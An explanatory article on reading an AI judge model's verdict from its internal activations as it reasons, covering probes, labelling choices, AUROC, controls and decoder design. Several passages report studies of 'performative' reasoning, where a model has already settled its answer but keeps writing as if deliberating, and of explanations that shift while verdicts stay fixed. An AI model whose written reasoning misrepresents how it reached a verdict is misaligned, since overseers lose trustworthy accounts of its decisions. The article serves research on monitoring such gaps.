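# Reading a judge model's verdict from its activations while it reasons

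## What is a judge model, and what does it mean to read its verdict from activations?

A judge model is a language model that evaluates an answer, a pair of answers, or a case. It gives a verdict, such as "A is better", "correct" or "guilty", and many judge models first write out some reasoning, called the reasoning trace. The trace alone does not show when the verdict formed, so some researchers look at the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. They train a small function, called a decoder, to estimate the verdict from an activation. They then apply the decoder, without further training, at successive points in the reasoning.

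Judges mostly come in two formats. A pairwise judge gets a question with two answers and picks the better one. A pointwise judge gets a single answer and either marks it correct or incorrect or gives it a numerical score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample pointwise prompt in which the judge writes its reasoning and then rates the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Some prompts also supply a reference answer, which makes the task closer to checking than to judging. Reward models are similar, but they turn a question and an answer directly into a number without writing a reasoning trace that could be followed.

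Developers use a judge's verdicts to compare systems, rank models and, as Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) note in *Opening LLM Judges*, generate the preference data on which other models train. Pairwise judging dominates there, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise judging suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading students. A judge can also score another model's outputs during training, and that model can then learn the judge's errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

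The order of the answers can change a pairwise judge's verdict. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open judges on 534 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order changed the preferred answer in 32% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. This complicates building a decoder, because "A" names a position as well as an answer. A decoder that successfully predicts "A" may be detecting a bias toward whichever answer comes first.

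### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

In an invented example, a judge model compares two answers to the question of how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. Answer A is 2 hours 25 minutes and answer B is 2 hours 35 minutes. The judge writes that 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours, that 25 minutes remain, and that the first answer is therefore right. It then writes its verdict, "A".

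The judge handles this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the prompt takes 120 tokens, the reasoning 60 and the verdict one. The judge produces the 61 new tokens one at a time, and each depends on the prompt and all the new tokens before it.

The model starts with a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the activation at that layer. Layers contain attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose what to write next.

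The activations form a grid, with layers as rows and tokens as columns. A model with 36 layers that writes 60 tokens of reasoning fills 2,160 cells, and in a mid-sized model each cell holds a vector of about 4,000 numbers. A step is a chosen point in the trace where someone reads a cell. It can be a particular token, the end of a sentence, or a fixed share of the trace's length.

Attention only runs backwards, so a cell in the twentieth column can help determine the next token but cannot depend on text the judge has not yet written. A successful readout there therefore predicts the verdict from a partial trace. The model can also use earlier cells directly when it processes later tokens, without going through the written words. A leaning towards A could therefore persist in the activations for many tokens before any sentence mentions it, which is the basic reason activations might reveal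 a verdict earlier than the text does.

Existing studies of judges read activations at different points. Shaik and his co-authors used only the token position just before the verdict, at four layers. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three positions within the prompt, for judges that answer without a reasoning trace. Following a verdict through reasoning involves choosing a layer and reading its activations at successive tokens of the trace.

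Reading activations only at the end would miss most of how the judge reaches its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined the probabilities at the verdict token of a judge whose output format puts a reasoning field before the verdict field. By the time this judge reaches the verdict field, its written reasoning has already settled the verdict, and the verdict token only repeats it. In the train example, "the first answer is therefore right" reveals the verdict several tokens before "A".

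### A linear readout is a projection

The simplest useful decoder is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, plus a constant:

readout = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and w · h is how far h extends along that direction, multiplied by the length of w. The constant b shifts the zero point. Many studies then use the logistic function to convert the readout into a probability between 0 and 1, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

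As a simple example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the constant is zero. The judge has finished six comparisons, three with verdict A and three with verdict B, and the decoder reads one activation from each.

| Comparison | Final verdict | Activation | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| 2 | A | (0, 3) | 2.4 |
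| 3 | A | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 5 | B | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |
| 6 | B | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

For comparison 3, the sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. If readouts above zero count as A, the decoder gets five of the six right and misreads comparison 4.

A linear decoder ignores any part of the activation perpendicular to its direction. The activations (3, 0) and (7, −3) are far apart, but both give a readout of 1.8 because they differ only perpendicular to that direction. With 4,000 dimensions, there are 3,999 independent ways to move an activation without changing the readout.

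The model's last step is nearly the same operation. At the last layer, the model rescales its activations, and the score for the token "A" minus the score for the token "B" is then a projection of those activations onto a single direction. Mukherjee and Sitaram also apply this built-in readout to earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, and compare it with decoders that learn their own direction from examples.

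Most studies grade a decoder by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If A counts as positive in the table, the three A cases and three B cases make nine pairs, and the A case has the higher readout in eight of them. The exception is comparison 3 (0.4) against comparison 4 (0.6). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using only the first number of each activation would give 7/9, or 0.78, and using only the second would give 0.61 (a tie counts as half), so the slanted direction separates the A and B cases better than either number alone.

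AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this also means it can't show whether a decoder's threshold is in the right place. If 5 is added to all six readouts, the AUROC stays at 0.89 because their order hasn't changed. But a decoder with its threshold still at zero now labels every case A and gets half of them wrong. Something similar can happen when researchers apply a decoder from one step of the reasoning to another, where it may still rank the cases well but need a different threshold.

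Decoders also differ in what they predict. Shaik and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.850 for predicting whether the judge Qwen3-8B will change its preference when the two answers swap places, so the figure does not directly measure how well the decoder predicts which answer wins. Jang and colleagues predict whether the answer under evaluation is correct according to the benchmark. Their readout scored 0.741 at the end of that answer, before the judge had received any question about it, then 0.812 after the question and 0.818 just before the verdict, so most of the signal was present before the question. They use "judgment" for the model's internal assessment and "verdict" for what it then states, and the two can differ. A decoder that predicts correctness well can also disagree with the judge when the judge is wrong.

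A good score shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations. To test whether the model also uses that information, researchers change activations during a run.

### Does the reasoning form the verdict?

A judge's reasoning trace could read like deliberation, with criteria listed and answers compared, even if the judge had settled on its verdict before writing the first sentence. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing it. The paper studies models that answer multiple-choice questions, not judges, but the same worry easily extends to judges.

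The usual training of judges doesn't rule out a trace that only justifies a verdict already reached. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method, in which the judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the correct label and 0 if it doesn't, and every token in the trace gets the same credit. A trace whose reasoning determined the verdict therefore gets the same reward as one that only justified it afterward, if both end on the same verdict.

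Behaviour alone shows that a judge's reasoning can affect its verdict. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small judge models a question, the reference answer and a student's answer, and asked whether the student was correct. Thirteen of the judges did this under two token budgets, one of 10 tokens, which required a one-word answer, and one of 8,192 tokens, where they explained their reasoning before answering.

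With the longer budget, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.01% to 85.50% on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems with altered numbers and wording. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, where the student has to work out which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 16 points on the same WinoGrande problems, while LLaMA-3.2-1B, the weakest judge at 10 tokens, gained 43 points on the school mathematics set GSM8K. Of the 13 judges, eight did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general reasoning with reasoned verdicts.

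Since each of these verdicts is either right or wrong, a fall of 10.51 points means that at least 10.51% of them went from right to wrong, which is over 2,000 of about 21,000 judgments. Formatting trouble doesn't explain the fall, because across all the benchmarks Qwen2.5-3B gave a legible verdict at least 99.8% of the time under both budgets. Laddha and colleagues found that the new errors cluster where the student's working is partly right but the final answer is wrong, and they suggest that the judge follows the student's steps and is persuaded by them. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the errors without examining the model's internals.

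The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the two reasoning budgets used different prompts. Qwen3-4B also switched into its thinking mode and sampled its tokens at random for the long budget, whereas its quick verdicts were deterministic. Qwen2.5-3B was deterministic both times, so its fall is better evidence than Qwen3-4B's rise. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the rise. It kept the content of the prompt the same and only turned thinking on or off. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 60.09% to 78.78% on the hard chat comparisons of the benchmark RewardBench, but by less than four points on the safety comparisons.

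Thinking often leaves a model's verdict unchanged. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes of five large models on moral cases, taking the majority of three samples in each mode. The verdict changed in 1% of cases for Claude and Gemini and in 9% for Qwen3.5-397B, the least stable of the five. In all five models, the ethical framework the model claimed to apply changed more often than the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that the explanations of five small judges changed substantially under different labelling conditions even when the verdict did not. These results make it doubtful that the written reasons always produce the verdict.

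But getting the same verdict with and without reasoning doesn't show when the judge reached it. In the train example, the verdict may have been fixed at A before the judge wrote a word, or it may have been undetermined until the judge subtracted the times, even though a quick guess would also have given A. Comparing budgets can't distinguish these cases, because it gives only one verdict with no reasoning and one with full reasoning. To see what happens in between, researchers can cut the trace off at some step and make the judge answer at once, then compare this forced verdict with the final verdict it reaches when allowed to finish. Or they can leave the trace intact and apply a decoder at every step. The resulting series of readouts, called the readout trajectory, may favor A from the first token, drift slowly toward A, or switch from B to A halfway through.

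## How is a verdict decoder trained?

A probe is a decoder that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. To build one for verdicts, they run the judge on many comparisons, save activations from each run, label each activation, and train the probe to predict the labels. The choice of label determines what the probe's predictions mean. Researchers also have to split the data into training and test sets properly for the reported score to be meaningful.

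Shaik and colleagues, for example, asked four judge models for brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a one-token verdict, all within 256 tokens. Each judge always picked the most probable next token, so repeating a run would produce the same text. The researchers saved that text, fed it through the judge again to record the activations, and checked that the judge would still choose the same verdict. They kept a pair of responses only if all four judges gave a usable verdict in both orders. That left 534 of 620 pairs, so the results cover only comparisons where every judge followed the format.

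### Four possible labels

Suppose a judge compares two summaries of a news story, A and B, and human raters preferred A. The judge would answer A if stopped halfway through its reasoning, but it continues and chooses B. A researcher could give the activation from the halfway point any of four labels.

| Label | Value here | What the readout estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | B | The verdict the judge will give at the end |
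| Forced verdict at that step | A | The verdict the judge would give if it had to answer now |
| Human or reference label | A | Which answer is better, according to people or an answer key |
| Whether the judge errs | Yes | How likely the final verdict is to be wrong |

The judge's final verdict is the natural label for studying when the verdict forms, and it needs no human annotation. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains probes on reasoning models that are not judges. It distinguishes between labels copied from a dataset and labels that record the model's own behaviour.

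Every step of a trace is labelled with the final verdict, including steps where the outcome may still be open. A probe trained on those early steps picks up whatever correlates with the eventual verdict, such as the length of the answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which studies reasoning models in general, uses both final-outcome labels and labels that change from step to step. On logic problems, it labels every step with the truth value that the reasoning finally reaches. For bracket-matching problems, the label is the number of brackets still open at that step.

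A forced verdict can also change from step to step. To get one, researchers cut the reasoning trace after a step, add a cue such as "My verdict is", and run the model again. Doing this for 60 steps in each of 534 comparisons takes 32,040 extra runs, whereas a linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation at each step. Forced verdicts can serve as training labels for a decoder that needs less compute, or as a separate measurement to compare with the decoder's output. Boppana and colleagues use them as a separate measurement in their study of multiple-choice answering.

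In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) labeled each step in another way. They copied an activation from a model's worked solution into a run where the same model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. On average, 17% of the activations in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B produced a correct answer. On new questions, linear probes could distinguish these activations from the ones that failed, with a mean AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. These models were solving problems, not judging, but the same method could label a judge's activations by the verdict they produce.

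A decoder trained on human or reference labels may be more accurate than the judge, so it can be useful as an evaluator, but it is a poor guide to when the judge reached its own verdict.

An error label marks whether the judge's final verdict differs from the reference label. In a two-way choice without ties, any two of the verdict, the reference label and the error label determine the third. For example, if the verdict is A and the judge is wrong, the reference label is B. But a linear probe that can read both the verdict and the reference label may still fail to detect errors. Errors occur in two opposite cases, verdict A with reference B and verdict B with reference A. If the activation represents the verdict and the reference as two independent directions, no single linear boundary separates these cases from the correct ones.

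### Layer, token and scale

Theory gives little guidance on which layer holds the clearest signal, so researchers try several. Shaik and colleagues compared the layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth and the second-to-last layer. They read only the token before the verdict, whereas *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* reads the last token of each reasoning step, at every layer. The last token is a sensible choice because it can attend to the whole step.

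The numbers within an activation can differ greatly in size, so researchers usually standardise each one by subtracting its mean over the training cases and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty described below would most heavily penalise dimensions with small values, which need large weights to have any effect. The mean and standard deviation must come from the training cases alone, since using the test cases would leak information about those cases into the probe. Both values become part of the decoder, and anyone who applies it elsewhere has to use the same ones.

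### Fitting a logistic probe

The standard choice is logistic regression, which passes the linear readout through the logistic function, also called the sigmoid:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the label y is 1 for verdict A and 0 for verdict B, training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

over the N training cases. The part in brackets, the cross-entropy, is small when the probe gives a high probability to the right label. In the six-case table from the previous section, comparison 1 had a readout of 1.8 and verdict A, so p is 0.86 and the case adds 0.15 to the sum. Comparison 4 had a readout of 0.6 but verdict B. There p is 0.65, and the case adds 1.04.

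The last term penalises large weights. A probe with about 4,000 weights can normally fit any labelling of 534 cases perfectly, even a random one, and without the penalty the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew without limit. A larger λ forces the probe to rely on patterns that many cases share. Shaik and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0.0001 to 10.

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is rare. Only 17% of the copied activations in Mehrafarin and Konstas's data succeeded, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. They therefore balanced the two classes in the training set and reported AUROC.

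A simpler alternative needs no optimisation at all. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation of the A cases minus the average of the B cases:

w = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

In the six-case table, the A cases average (1.67, 0.67) and the B cases average (0, −0.33), so the direction is the difference between them, (1.67, 1). Along it, the A cases score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.3, and the B cases score 1.7, −2.3 and −0.3. The AUROC is 1, compared with 0.89 for the direction used earlier. But a threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores, about 1.56, would still misread comparison 4, a B case that scores 1.7. The direction was also computed from these same six cases, so its perfect ranking doesn't show how well it would rank new ones.

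The two methods generally give different directions. If the same noise appears in two dimensions of the activation, logistic regression can use one to cancel the noise in the other. This improves prediction, but the resulting weights may not point from one class towards the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas give this as their reason for using class averages instead of their probes' weights to change the model's activations.

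### Holding out whole questions

To test a probe on unseen cases, researchers need to hold out whole questions, with all their traces and steps, because cases that share a question are not fully separate. In the MT-Bench data that Shaik and colleagues used, each question comes with 30 comparisons. If 20 of them went into training and 10 into testing, the probe could score well by detecting which question a comparison came from. The problem gets worse when researchers take activations at many steps of a trace. The 60 activations from one trace all have the same final verdict and closely resemble their neighbours, so a random split would put near-copies of the training cases into the test set.

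Training also includes choosing the layer and the penalty. Four layers and six penalties make 24 settings, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Shaik and colleagues therefore used nested cross-validation. They divided the questions into five parts and held out one part at a time. They chose the settings by three-fold cross-validation on the other four parts, fitted the probe on those four, and scored it on the held-out part. After five rounds, every comparison had one prediction from a probe tuned and fitted without its question.

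Settings were chosen using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score gets worse when the probabilities are too high or too low overall.

### Probes that use several tokens

The information about a verdict may be spread over the trace, with one remark about answer A and a later one about answer B. An attention probe handles this by learning how much weight to give each token. In its simplest form it has two learned vectors, q and v, and at step t it computes

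a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

readout = Σ_i a_i (v · h_i) + b

where both sums run over the tokens up to t. Suppose there are two tokens, with q · h equal to 0 and 2 and v · h equal to −1 and 3. The weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so with b at zero the readout is 2.5, where a plain average would give 1.

Boppana and colleagues train one such probe per layer to predict a model's final multiple-choice answer. They cut the training traces at random points so that each probe works on partial traces of any length, then apply it at every position. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* applies a small neural network to each token and keeps the highest value each feature has reached so far.

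Pooling across tokens makes a probe's trajectory harder to interpret. If an attention probe puts most of its weight on token 10, its readout at token 50 may still come mainly from token 10. A flat trajectory could mean that the model's activations indicate the same verdict throughout, or that the probe keeps using the same early token. With a running maximum, a feature's value can rise but never fall, so it is harder to see when the model shifts away from a verdict. A probe that reads one activation at a time avoids both problems but misses information elsewhere in the trace.

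In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a judge the same comparison twice, once followed by a statement that Choice 1 is better and once by a statement that Choice 2 is. They centre each set of activations on its own mean, subtract one run's activation from the other's, and fit a logistic probe to the difference. The subtraction cancels most of what the two prompts have in common, such as the topic. A version without labels instead uses the direction in which these differences vary most.

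On MT-Bench, both versions reached an F1 score (which counts both missed cases and false alarms) of roughly 0.8 against the majority view of human raters. These judges answered without reasoning first. Using this method to follow a reasoning trace would take two extra runs per step, each ending in a statement the judge had not written.

### Reading the verdict without a probe

The judge's logits, the scores it computes for each possible next token, give a readout that needs no training. If z_A and z_B are the logits of the two verdict tokens, the probability of A, given that the next token is A or B, is sigmoid(z_A − z_B).

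A judge's logits can contain more information than its verdict. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied judges that rate a single answer without reasoning first. When they sampled ten ratings per answer, even the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. They replaced the sampled rating with an average of all possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities. A judge that assigns probability 0.5 to a rating of 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9 would then score the answer 7.7. In pairwise tests, this average generally matched or beat sampled ratings on a ten-point scale. It failed for Prometheus, a model specially trained as a judge, which did not follow the new prompt, but a linear probe on Prometheus's activations still recovered a useful signal.

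The logit lens reads the verdict logits directly from an earlier layer, skipping the layers after it. Earlier layers may store the same information in different directions than the final layer does, so the tuned lens first passes the activation through a linear map learned for that layer. Researchers usually train this map to reproduce the model's final output, which requires some text but no verdict labels.

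Mukherjee and Sitaram applied both lenses to judges at the position where the verdict appears. The typical judge's verdict first became readable at about 91% of the model's depth. On easy comparisons, it became readable at the same depth with both lenses, so the extra training did not help. On comparisons where the better-looking answer was the worse one, the untrained lens gave the wrong verdict at every depth. This is expected if the judge itself is wrong, because a lens is designed to predict the judge's output rather than the human label.

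A lens is also weak in the middle of a trace because it estimates the next token, which is almost never a verdict there. After "14:40 to 16:40 is two", the judge in the train example is about to write "hours". The lens still gives logits for "A" and "B", but their difference may reflect grammar more than the judge's preference, especially since "A" is also an English word.

### When the verdict token is the wrong place to look

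Taking the reading at the verdict token instead doesn't help if the judge reasons first, because that token only repeats the written conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* measured this on gpt-oss-120b, which checked claims against evidence and could label them supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict it gave was 1.000 and the minimum was 0.99998. In 57 of these responses, the dataset's label was "conflicting" but the judge answered "supported" or "refuted", and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

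A judge may be this close to certain even when it has found evidence on both sides. In a separate experiment in the same paper, judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before ruling. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 27 claims that the dataset labelled conflicting, and for 18 of them it had listed evidence against the side it picked. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 23 of 33.

Reading the logits at the first token of the response, before any reasoning, has the opposite problem, because the judge may not be about to give a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told judges to answer with exactly one character and switched off the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models. Three Qwen3 judges still failed to begin with a verdict token on 12% to 49% of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with known correct answers. Some evaluation software takes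 the larger of the two verdict logits anyway, which on such pairs forces a verdict from a judge that was about to write something else.

These forced verdicts mostly depended on the order of the answers. Villuri and colleagues collected 924 answer pairs where the judge did not begin with a verdict, and swapped the order of the answers. The forced verdict switched to the other answer on 829 pairs (89.7%), compared with 439 (47.5%) when the judge could write its full response. In 827 of the 829 pairs, the forced verdict was for the first answer in both orders.

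An accuracy check would hardly have caught this. In seven of ten test conditions, the two ways of reading the verdict differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, because the judge was near chance on these difficult pairs either way. Training on such forced verdicts could produce a decoder for "first answer" that researchers mistake for a decoder of the judge's emerging judgment.

Villuri and colleagues forced verdicts only at the start, so the size of the effect after half a page of reasoning remains unknown. Their remedy, which should also work at that point, is to let the judge keep writing after the cut until it states a verdict, and to report how often it would have begun with one unprompted. That share has to be measured in the setup being used, because it can vary with details such as the verdict tokens. Changing them from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised it from 51% to 68% for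 Qwen3-8B on the same pairs.

A verdict token at the start of the output doesn't always match the conclusion. In 15 of 271 cases, Qwen3-4B's output began with one letter but its reasoning concluded with the other.

### Estimating whether a reasoning judge is right

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained with error labels on judges that write a reasoning trace. Each probe outputs the probability that the judge's verdict is correct. The study tested eight judges with 8 to 109 billion parameters, including three trained specifically for judging.

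For training they drew 4,000 examples at random from a dataset of answer pairs, half with human preferences and half with objectively correct answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. The prompt told the judge to express any uncertainty in its reasoning. The probe read the activation at the last token, from a layer near the middle (layer 16 in the 8B and 32B models, layer 32 in the 70B ones). It was a single linear function, and in place of a sigmoid the researchers cut its output off at 0 and 1. They trained it for ten passes through the data with the Brier score as the loss:

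loss = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier loss rewards calibrated probabilities. If verdicts of a certain kind are correct 70% of the time, a probe that assigns them probability p has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7. Cross-entropy has the same property, but the Brier loss gave better calibration in most of the reported comparisons. This may be partly because the Brier probe has no sigmoid, which cross-entropy probes normally need.

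Calibration means that verdicts with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues measure it mainly with the Kuiper statistic. They sort the n verdicts by confidence S, with R equal to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and add up the weighted errors:

C_k = (1/n) Σ_(j≤k) S_j (R_j − S_j)

The statistic is the highest value of this running total minus the lowest, including its starting value of zero. A long run of overconfident or underconfident verdicts makes the statistic large, and the factor S_j gives confident verdicts more influence. The results for Llama 70B are below, where lower values are better.

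| Test data | Probe | Confidence stated by the judge | Agreement among 10 sampled verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (same source as training) | 0.017 | 0.135 | 0.211 |
| Human preferences (same source) | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.231 |
| JudgeBench | 0.062 | 0.152 | 0.231 |
| RewardBench | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

The probe takes about a tenth of the compute needed to sample ten verdicts, because it needs only one run of the judge. The exception is RewardBench, where the probe did worse than the judge's own stated confidence for seven of the eight judges. The judges were correct about 86% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 63% on the human preferences in the training source. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the result to the probe's caution, which they consider an advantage where false confidence is harmful. The result also shows that the probe's calibration depends on how hard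 the test questions are.

A decoder can also be well calibrated without being informative. If a judge is right 55% of the time, a decoder that always outputs 0.55 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Llama 8B to 0.71 for Qwen 32B. In the paper's own figures, other methods scored higher for two of the seven judges and the probes never led by more than about two points, although the paper describes the probes as better than competing methods. For the weaker judges, the probes therefore mostly supplied a realistic average confidence.

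Because the draw was random, pairs that share a question could have landed in both training and test data, which raises a further doubt about the first two rows of the table. The approach also needs access to the judge's activations and known correct verdicts, and the probe may need retraining if the judge is retrained. The probe reads only the last token, so it gives one estimate per verdict and doesn't show how that estimate changes as the judge reasons.

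### Controls

A flaw in the procedure can also produce a high score on held-out questions. The easiest check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. The score should then be close to chance. If it isn't, information is leaking from the training data to the test data.

Shuffling can't show whether a probe is memorising features of the input that recur in the test set. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for this purpose, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising words, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can memorise. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For a judge's trace, one could assign "A" or "B" at random to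 every word in the vocabulary. If a flexible probe learns these labels nearly as well as the real verdict, its accuracy gives little reason to think the activations contain a verdict in any accessible form. This is one argument for linear probes, which have less capacity to learn a task by themselves.

Another control tests whether the activations are needed at all. Shaik and colleagues built a baseline from the judge's stated confidence, verdict logits and choice, along with the lengths of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, the baseline predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.850 for the probe, so it achieved nearly four fifths of the probe's advantage over chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline was almost at chance, at 0.508, while the probe reached 0.621.

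They also compared only cases where the judge had made the same choice, so the probe could not score higher by detecting the choice itself. Qwen3-8B's probe fell to 0.785 and the baseline to 0.660, which strengthens the case for the activations. However, the baseline was linear, and a more flexible one might have narrowed the gap.

When researchers run the probe at each step of a reasoning trace, the fair baseline is a classifier that reads the same text up to that step. The activations add something new only at steps where the probe beats this classifier. In the train example, those steps come before the judge writes that the first answer is right.

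Length needs separate treatment because it can predict the label very well. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is deliberately the more polished one, always choosing the shorter answer agrees with the human label 79.9% of the time. To remove such a feature, researchers use linear regression to predict each activation from it, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on what is left. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this with nine features, including length, position and formatting, and their probes' accuracy on these comparisons fell from 0.846 to 0.686, compared with 0.507 for shuffled labels. They also tested on a subset where length was balanced between the better and worse answers.

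Both methods correct only for features that someone thought to measure, and the regression removes only their linear effect. They can also remove too much. If longer answers in a dataset are better because they are more complete, subtracting the effect of length also removes part of the quality signal.

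## Why is the decoder fixed before the reasoning is analysed?

To get a readout at each of 60 steps, a researcher can train one decoder and apply it 60 times, or train 60 decoders, one per step. A fixed decoder has the same weights and constant throughout:

s_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t is the activation at step t and s_t is the readout. A refitted decoder has new weights and a new constant at every step:

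s_t = w_t · h_t + b_t

The two designs differ in what can make the readout move. With a fixed decoder, the change from one step to the next is

s_(t+1) − s_t = w · (h_(t+1) − h_t)

so it comes entirely from the activations. With a refitted decoder, the change is

s_(t+1) − s_t = w_(t+1) · (h_(t+1) − h_t) + (w_(t+1) − w_t) · h_t + (b_(t+1) − b_t)

and the last two terms come from retraining the decoder. Suppose the activation is (1, 2) at two successive steps, the constant is zero, and the weights go from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The readout falls from 2 to 1 even though the activation hasn't changed.

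Comparing refitted decoders by their accuracy at each step therefore makes more sense than comparing their raw readouts. But high accuracy at a step shows only that the activations there contain some information related to the verdict, and that information may differ from step to step.

### When answer length looks like a verdict

Suppose a judge's activations consist of two numbers. At the last step of the reasoning, the first number represents the verdict, with +2 for A and −2 for B, and the second number is 0. At an early step, the first number is 0 and the second represents which answer is longer, with +2 for A and −2 for B. In this dataset the judge always chooses the longer answer, so length predicts the verdict perfectly.

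| Step | Final verdict | Activation | Fixed decoder | Refitted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Early | B | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 |
| Last | A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Last | B | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The fixed decoder, trained at the last step, has the direction (1, 0). At the early step it gives 0 for every comparison, meaning "no verdict yet", and its AUROC is 0.5. The refitted decoder switches to (0, 1) at the early step and is 100% accurate at both steps. The early activations contain only the relative length of the answers, which the judge could get from the prompt, but a reader who saw only the refitted decoder's accuracy could easily conclude that the judge had settled on its verdict from the start.

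Both results are correct. The refitted decoder is the right choice for testing whether the final verdict is predictable at a given step, for example to stop a judge early and save compute. The fixed decoder is better for finding when the activation pattern associated with the verdict at the end of the reasoning first appears. A readout of 0 from the fixed decoder doesn't prove that the judge is undecided, because the model may represent the same verdict along a different axis earlier in the reasoning, and a decoder trained on activations from the end would miss it.

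A fixed decoder can still mislead if its training data come from the wrong steps. If the researcher pools the activations from both steps, the best single direction is (1, 1), which gives +2 or −2 at the early step as well as the last one. This decoder has the same problem as the refitted one, because when it succeeds early, the reason could be a feature that matters only early. The same is true of the probes that Boppana and colleagues trained, which pooled activations from multiple-choice traces cut at random points.

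### How existing studies use the two designs

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in vectors instead of written words. It refits the decoder by training a separate logistic classifier at each step to estimate the probabilities of two modes, A and B. This is a reasonable way to measure how much information about the modes is available at each step.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, which also studies reasoning models that aren't judges, uses the same probe for the whole sequence. It tests whether the trajectory of the probe's values predicts the model's behaviour better than the final value alone. Because both predictions use the same probe, any improvement from the trajectory must come from the earlier readouts, not from a better-trained probe.

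Sometimes researchers also have to fix the model that supplies the activations. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to estimate whether each step of a model's reasoning is performative, while reinforcement learning changes that model. The researchers train the probe once and apply it to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processes text written by the changing model. If they had used the changing model's activations, a new score could have come from either different text or a different representation of the same text. The same problem would arise if developers updated a judge model during a study.

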